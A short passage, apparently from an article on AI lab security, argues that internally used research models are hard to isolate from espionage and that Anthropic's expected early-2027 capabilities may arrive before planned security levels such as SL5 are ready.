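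A research model is also the hardest kind to isolate, because its value comes from staff and AI agents using it every day. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers as soon as early 2027. That is months before its July target for better security, and at least a year before the task force expects SL5 to be ready. A developer that withheld such a model before then might face the added spying with much the same defences as before.
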